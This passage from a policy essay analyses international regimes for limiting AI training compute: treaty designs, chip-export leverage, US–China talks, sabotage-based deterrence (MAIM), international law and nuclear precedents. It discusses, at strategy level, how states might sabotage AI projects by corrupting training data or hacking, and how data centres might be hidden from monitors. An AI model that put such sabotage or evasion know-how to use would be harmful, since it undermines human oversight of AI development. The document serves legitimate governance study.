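| Executive Council | The United States and China at first, possibly others later | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
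| Council decisions | By consensus | Mostly by majority |
| Assembly of all members | None | One vote for each state |
| Funding | Council members | All members, on a scale derived from the UN's |
| Information about declared training runs | Goes to the agency, the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |

The first version costs smaller states little, but it gives them little say and could expose their secrets. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to provide all its training code and data, and inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the run on site. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices and allows more automated checks at sensitive facilities. A French or Indian developer would still be showing its methods to representatives of the two countries most able to profit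 from them.

The second version protects secrets better and gives every member a vote, but more governments would have to agree before the council could act. Scher and colleagues keep their council small so that the regime can respond quickly. They also expect countries with large economies or armed forces to join only if the terms suit their interests, and do not specify which of them would get a seat.

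Equal treatment is difficult even when the rules are the same for everyone. The NPT openly divides its members into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same training limits for the United States and China as for everyone else. However, it lets people keep using models trained before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, of which there were between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. A state that had none of these could not legally train an equivalent while the limit remained, so it might ask for guaranteed access to other members' models.

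Staged entry would reduce the risk of joining. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. A compute regime could begin with the largest sites. In one option suggested by Scher and colleagues, members would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and bring them under monitoring within 10 days, then do the same for those with more than 10,000 within another 30 days. They warn that a slower start also gives states more time to hide chips. The regime could respond by releasing new chips to a state only as it completed each stage.

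### Objections to withholding chips

The most common objection is that a state denied chips will make its own. India's nuclear industry is an example. Suppliers restricted their exports after India's 1974 nuclear test, and India built most of its reactors itself. Belfield replies that US export controls already create this incentive, so an agreement would add little to it. He also argued in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that a fully independent chip industry was years or even decades away.

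That second argument looks weaker now, because ChinaTalk estimates that most of the compute in China is smuggled or domestically made. China still depends on foreign suppliers, but it has much more to fall back on than Belfield's argument suggests.

Selling chips may not slow domestic production either. Tang and Tran find that the American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 does not appear to have changed China's push to build its own AI industry. They suggest that China may rely on the imports only until its own production grows. If so, China will depend less on imported chips whether or not others withhold them, and how much a regime could obtain in the meantime matters more.

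The H200 decision also reduces what a regime could offer, because Chinese companies may be able to buy these chips without their government accepting any limit on training. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. A state that expects to be able to buy the chips anyway has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for them.

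A related objection is that the bargaining power is temporary. In the invented example, the chip-maker joined once its rival did, because joining was worth 50 and staying out 45. Suppose its own chips then improved until the work they could do was worth 58, while the other numbers stayed the same. Staying out would now be worth 53, so the chip-maker would want to leave. Tang and Tran add that monitoring can shorten how long the influence lasts, because each new condition gives a buyer another reason to find a different supplier.

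Belfield answers that advanced chips go out of date so quickly that a state cannot rely on a stockpile. This is a good answer for a state that imports chips, but not for one whose own factories keep improving. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has a better answer for a state that makes its own, arguing that no outside country could make the most advanced chips if China, the United States and their close allies were all members. That works only if China has already joined. Otherwise, China can ignore the embargo and perhaps sell chips to other states that the regime has turned away.

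Some states may see the regime as a way for the United States to keep its lead. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, as well as unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. These objections would apply to an agreement among US allies to withhold chips from China.

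Yao Xu and Li Chenyao's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (Fudan University, 2026) examines a draft American rule, known from leaks, that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. According to the paper, a foreign company that wanted more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed prior approval, and might have had to disclose its customers and the architecture of its models. For more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in American AI.

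Yao and Li compare a data centre under such rules to an American "enclave" on foreign soil. They predict that the rules would split AI development into two camps, one centred on the United States and the other forced to develop independently. They accept part of the American reasoning, agreeing that a complete cut-off could speed up foreign chip-making, whereas limited sales might keep competitors behind for longer and at less cost.

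Yao and Li report that the United Arab Emirates removed Huawei equipment, accepted other security conditions and promised about $1.4 trillion of investment in American energy and AI projects over ten years. In November 2025 the United States approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies, one in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. This is evidence that a state that depends on imported chips may make large concessions to get them. But none of the conditions Yao and Li describe limited the size of a training run, so the case also supports the suspicion that the United States would use its control over chips for commercial advantage.

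The United States could best answer this suspicion by accepting the same limits and inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. That should make the agreement more acceptable to China but harder to pass in Washington.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about limiting compute. At a May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* says they scheduled the next discussions for November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed uncontrollable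 AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible topics.

Even the incident channel would first require domestic rules in both countries. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that these rules would have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to their governments. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship could support.

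Chips remain a source of conflict between the US and China. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI the same day.

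The Shenzhen meeting produced one agreement on AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned AI chips, according to Head Topics. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

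Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. That may be true, and separating them would help with agreements on incidents or military decisions, but it would also remove the main thing the United States could offer in exchange for limits on training. The proposals by Belfield and by Scher and colleagues both depend on combining the two subjects.

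China also wants a wider forum. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington an important pathway but said the United Nations should have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance, Yeni Şafak reports. The version of the MIRI proposal with an assembly of all members would fit this better than one with a council of two. Trump's opposition to global rules makes either arrangement hard to imagine while he is president.

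### Calls to slow down together

Developers face a similar problem to states, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and several researchers at DeepMind signed it. The letter said the pause should be verifiable and "include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. A government can impose one on companies in its own territory, but the letter did not say what should happen if another country's government refused.

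Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A company can admit evaluators whatever its competitors do, but its willingness to slow down depends on theirs. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

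A company that stays out of a monitoring regime can weaken it without breaking any promise. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and give Elon Musk as an example. He has warned that AI threatens human civilisation, but has also indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. He founded his AI company, xAI, in the same year he signed the letter calling for a pause.

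## What can be done if a non-participant refuses?

A state or developer that turns down every offer to join can keep training with the chips it has. Others can respond with measures ranging from a written protest to a missile strike. The table lists the options from mildest to most severe. Its times are rough estimates, which can be compared with the length of a large training run, perhaps one to three months.

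| Response | Who could act | Time to take effect | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any government, or the regime's agency | Days | Something unexplained, such as a warehouse with far too much cooling equipment |
| Publicity | Governments, researchers, journalists | Days to publish, with uncertain effect | Evidence that the publisher can show openly |
| Loss of cloud service | Cloud companies and their governments | Hours or days | The customer's true identity |
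| Loss of new chips | Chipmakers and exporting governments | Months or years | Only the refusal to join, if the rule covers all outsiders |
| Sanctions on firms and people | Governments, alone or through the UN Security Council | Weeks to impose, months or years to hurt | Names, and proof of their part in the project |
| Interception of shipments | Customs officers, port states, navies | Hours, for one shipment | Reliable information about that shipment |
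| Disruption of the project | States whose hackers or armed forces can reach it | Minutes to months | Near-certainty about the site and its use |

These responses matter most when the host government protects the developer or runs the project itself, because that government will not use its own laws to stop the project.

### Responses short of attack

A request for clarification takes little effort and may clear up an innocent misunderstanding. Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member must acknowledge a request within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The draft's Executive Council may also ask non-members for information, but they have no duty to answer, so their silence is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a member's would be.

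Publicity works best against a government that is trying to conceal what it is doing. In October 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba, after the Soviet ambassador had declined to say whether the missiles existed. Photographs would put little pressure on a non-participant that builds its data centres openly. Intelligence services may also withhold their best evidence to protect its source.

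Closing a cloud account can stop a training run already under way, but only if it uses rented chips. An embargo on new chips leaves existing ones running, probably for several years. But an embargo requires very little evidence, because a regime that refuses chips to all outsiders doesn't have to prove what any of them is doing.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) suggests economic sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans for countries that do not participate and continue dangerous AI development. Companies can survive such pressure if their government supports them. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and Huawei now makes about three-quarters of the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese chipmakers. Sanctions on individuals might work better, because few people have the necessary skills. The paper cites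 a common belief that only hundreds of researchers are critical to frontier AI. An engineer who could no longer travel or work abroad might turn the job down, though one who never planned to leave would lose little.

Interception can work quickly when someone knows which shipment to stop. In October 2003 the German owner of the ship BBC China agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials found uranium centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Stopping the ship would have been harder without the owner's help, because a navy generally may not stop a foreign ship on the high seas unless the state whose flag it flies consents. AI servers are valuable enough to travel by air, so customs officers at transit airports are better placed than navies to find them.

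### How many alarms would be false?

The severe responses need good evidence, and hidden data centres are rare enough to make that difficult. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could hold a large cluster, and 10 of them do. A test detects 90 per cent of the real clusters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings:

- It flags 9 of the 10 real clusters.
- It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent buildings.
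- Only 9 of about 109 flagged buildings, or 8 per cent, are real.

A second source can improve this greatly. Suppose that it has the same error rates and that its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first. It would confirm about 8 of the 9 real clusters and only 1 of the 100 innocent buildings, so about 89 per cent of the buildings flagged twice would be real. The general rule is:

odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate

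The odds start at about 1 to 999. Each flag multiplies them by 90, which gives about 0.09 to 1 after the first source and 8 to 1 after the second. But if investigators require two flags, they would miss about two of the ten real clusters instead of one.

The second source helps much less if the same kinds of buildings cause false alarms in both. Cryptocurrency mines, for example, can look like AI clusters in both thermal images and electricity records. If half of the 100 innocent buildings were such mines and the second source flagged them all, about 50 innocent buildings would remain alongside the 8 real clusters, and only 14 per cent of the buildings flagged twice would hold real clusters. A better check on a thermal image would be a delivery record for AI chips or testimony from someone who works at the site.

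An 8 per cent chance of guilt is enough to justify a letter, but even an 89 per cent chance is poor grounds for an attack, since about one target in nine would be innocent. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. The public case for the strike rested largely on a soil sample that officials said contained an ingredient of nerve gas, and nobody has since produced good evidence that the factory made chemical weapons.

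Even a real cluster may have an innocent purpose. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of US analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service.

### Protective actions in MIRI's draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues would let members attack an outsider's AI project. Article XII calls such attacks Protective Actions. A member may take one if it has "credible evidence" that any state or other actor is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, or is about to. The options include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.

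Except in emergencies, the article requires members to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before attacking. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and may not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the attack.

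That review comes after the attack, so one member can decide alone that the evidence is good enough. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

The conditions for an attack may also be broader than they sound. The version in If Anyone Builds It treats an unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. An outsider that trained a similar model for ordinary commercial use could therefore qualify as a target. A state that joined and then left would also remain a target.

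Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave all this out, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to state it because they think the threat is central to making the agreement work, and because written conditions may help prevent abuse. The precedents they cite include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

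### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would threaten sabotage even without an agreement. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI company Scale AI when the paper came out.

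The argument for deterrence begins with a state that tries to build superintelligence alone. That state may be able to dominate every other state if it succeeds, and it puts everyone in danger if it loses control of the system. Its rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they will try to stop it. They can do this through sabotage, because a large AI project is easy to spy on and hard to protect. A state that understands this will not make the attempt.

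The sabotage could begin quietly, with spies finding out how the project works and insiders or hackers then corrupting the training data or degrading the model. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which would help hide the sabotage. If this failed, the rivals could openly attack the cooling or power systems, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

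They doubt that a state could protect itself by building its data centres underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as an ordinary data centre, the cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside.

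The idea matters for non-participants because it does not require anyone to sign an agreement. However, it is meant to counter a bid for dominance, and most refusals to accept monitoring would not be one. If a state trained a model above a treaty's limit but remained well behind the leaders, its rivals would have much less reason to risk a conflict.

### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors, as one trigger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about as late as anyone could respond. A developer can also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger, a nuclear attack, is unmistakable.

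Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. The United States has hinted that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where the limit is. This argument is reasonable for attacks on a power grid, which everyone can recognise, but weaker for AI research, where a government might cross the line without knowing it.

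MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at something easier to observe, such as advanced chipmaking or a large concentration of computing power. This would make compute monitoring important to deterrence, because chip accounts and satellite images would show when someone was approaching the trigger. An earlier trigger would also mean threatening projects long before they were dangerous.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project that is spread over many sites. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer can restart from a saved copy of its model, and operators can switch off machines before an attack reaches them all. The MIRI analyst had seen sabotage slow projects in war games but never halt one. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit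 hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND had also pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so a determined government might as well continue, since the sabotage could fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is still useful because the government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. These are good reasons to expect delay, but a delay prevents superintelligence only if others use the time to reach an agreement or attack again.

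The danger of escalation is the most serious objection. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's projects for signs of a breakthrough. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a state that feared for its survival might accept the risk of nuclear war to stop a rival. Better computer security could make matters worse because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, only the threat of physical attack would remain if AI projects became very hard to hack.

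Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself, and that states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had named it. They argue that agreed steps and more openness would make an existing danger more manageable. They are probably right that governments already prepare such attacks. But a government that publicly threatens an attack risks its credibility if it doesn't follow through, so it is less free to do nothing than one that prepares in secret.

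Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and recommends protecting AI infrastructure so that an attack would gain little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. This approach conflicts with compute monitoring, since Mazarr's suggestions include concealing and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make data centres harder for monitors to find and count.

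### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The Charter makes two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force. Many lawyers accept that a state may also use force against an imminent attack. But training a model is not an armed attack, and the possibility that a model might give its owner new weapons next year hardly makes an attack imminent.

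States have made self-defence claims this broad before. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and said it was preventing a future nuclear attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 in support of Protective Actions, but a treaty cannot widen that article's self-defense exception against a state that has not joined. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another, but the outsider has made no such promise, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law. MAIM has an additional problem because the Charter also forbids threats of force. A hack that only spoils a training run might not count as force, but it could still violate the target's sovereignty.

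Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, and that norms will adapt as governments understand the danger. Norms would have to change a great deal before most states accepted a strike on a data centre as self-defence.

The Security Council has much wider powers than any group of states acting alone. If it finds a threat to peace, it can order all UN members, including those that never joined a compute treaty, to cut trade, freeze assets or stop shipments. The most useful precedent is Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. India, Israel and Pakistan must comply although they never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

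A resolution on AI similar to UN Security Council Resolution 1540 could require every state to register large clusters and stop private developers from exceeding a training limit. It would quickly reach developers whose governments had simply never joined. But Resolution 1540 is directed at private groups and does not limit states' own arsenals. Its committee collects reports from governments but cannot punish those that do little.

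A binding resolution also needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France). A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or an ally, so the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, could each block any binding action against them. No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend sanctions.

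### Detection and enforcement in North Korea

North Korea never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the treaty's monitoring network has recorded all six of the country's nuclear tests without needing access to its territory. The first, on 9 October 2006, was small, probably less than a kiloton. More than 20 seismic stations picked it up, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. More than a hundred stations recorded the sixth and largest test, in September 2017.

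Five days after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the UN Security Council banned trade in many weapons-related goods with the country and ordered states to freeze the assets of people and companies in its weapons programmes. Later resolutions restricted most of its exports. Scher sees a good deal of compliance with these sanctions but notes that some countries have broken them. But China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and a Russian veto in March 2024 ended the work of the UN experts who investigated violations.

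Sabotage did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American cyberattacks on it among the precedents for sabotaging AI projects. The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor in 1994, but an attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. North Korea now has nuclear weapons, which make an attack even more dangerous.

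Governments knew about every nuclear test but were unwilling to do what it would take to prevent the next one, so better detection would have changed little. With AI, they might not even know that a training run had happened, because it produces no signal comparable to the tremors that an underground nuclear explosion causes thousands of kilometres away. An embargo might hurt an AI programme faster than a nuclear one, since chips soon go out of date. But once a training run has finished, the developer can copy the model onto a few drives and hide them anywhere, so bombing the data centre would not eliminate the model.
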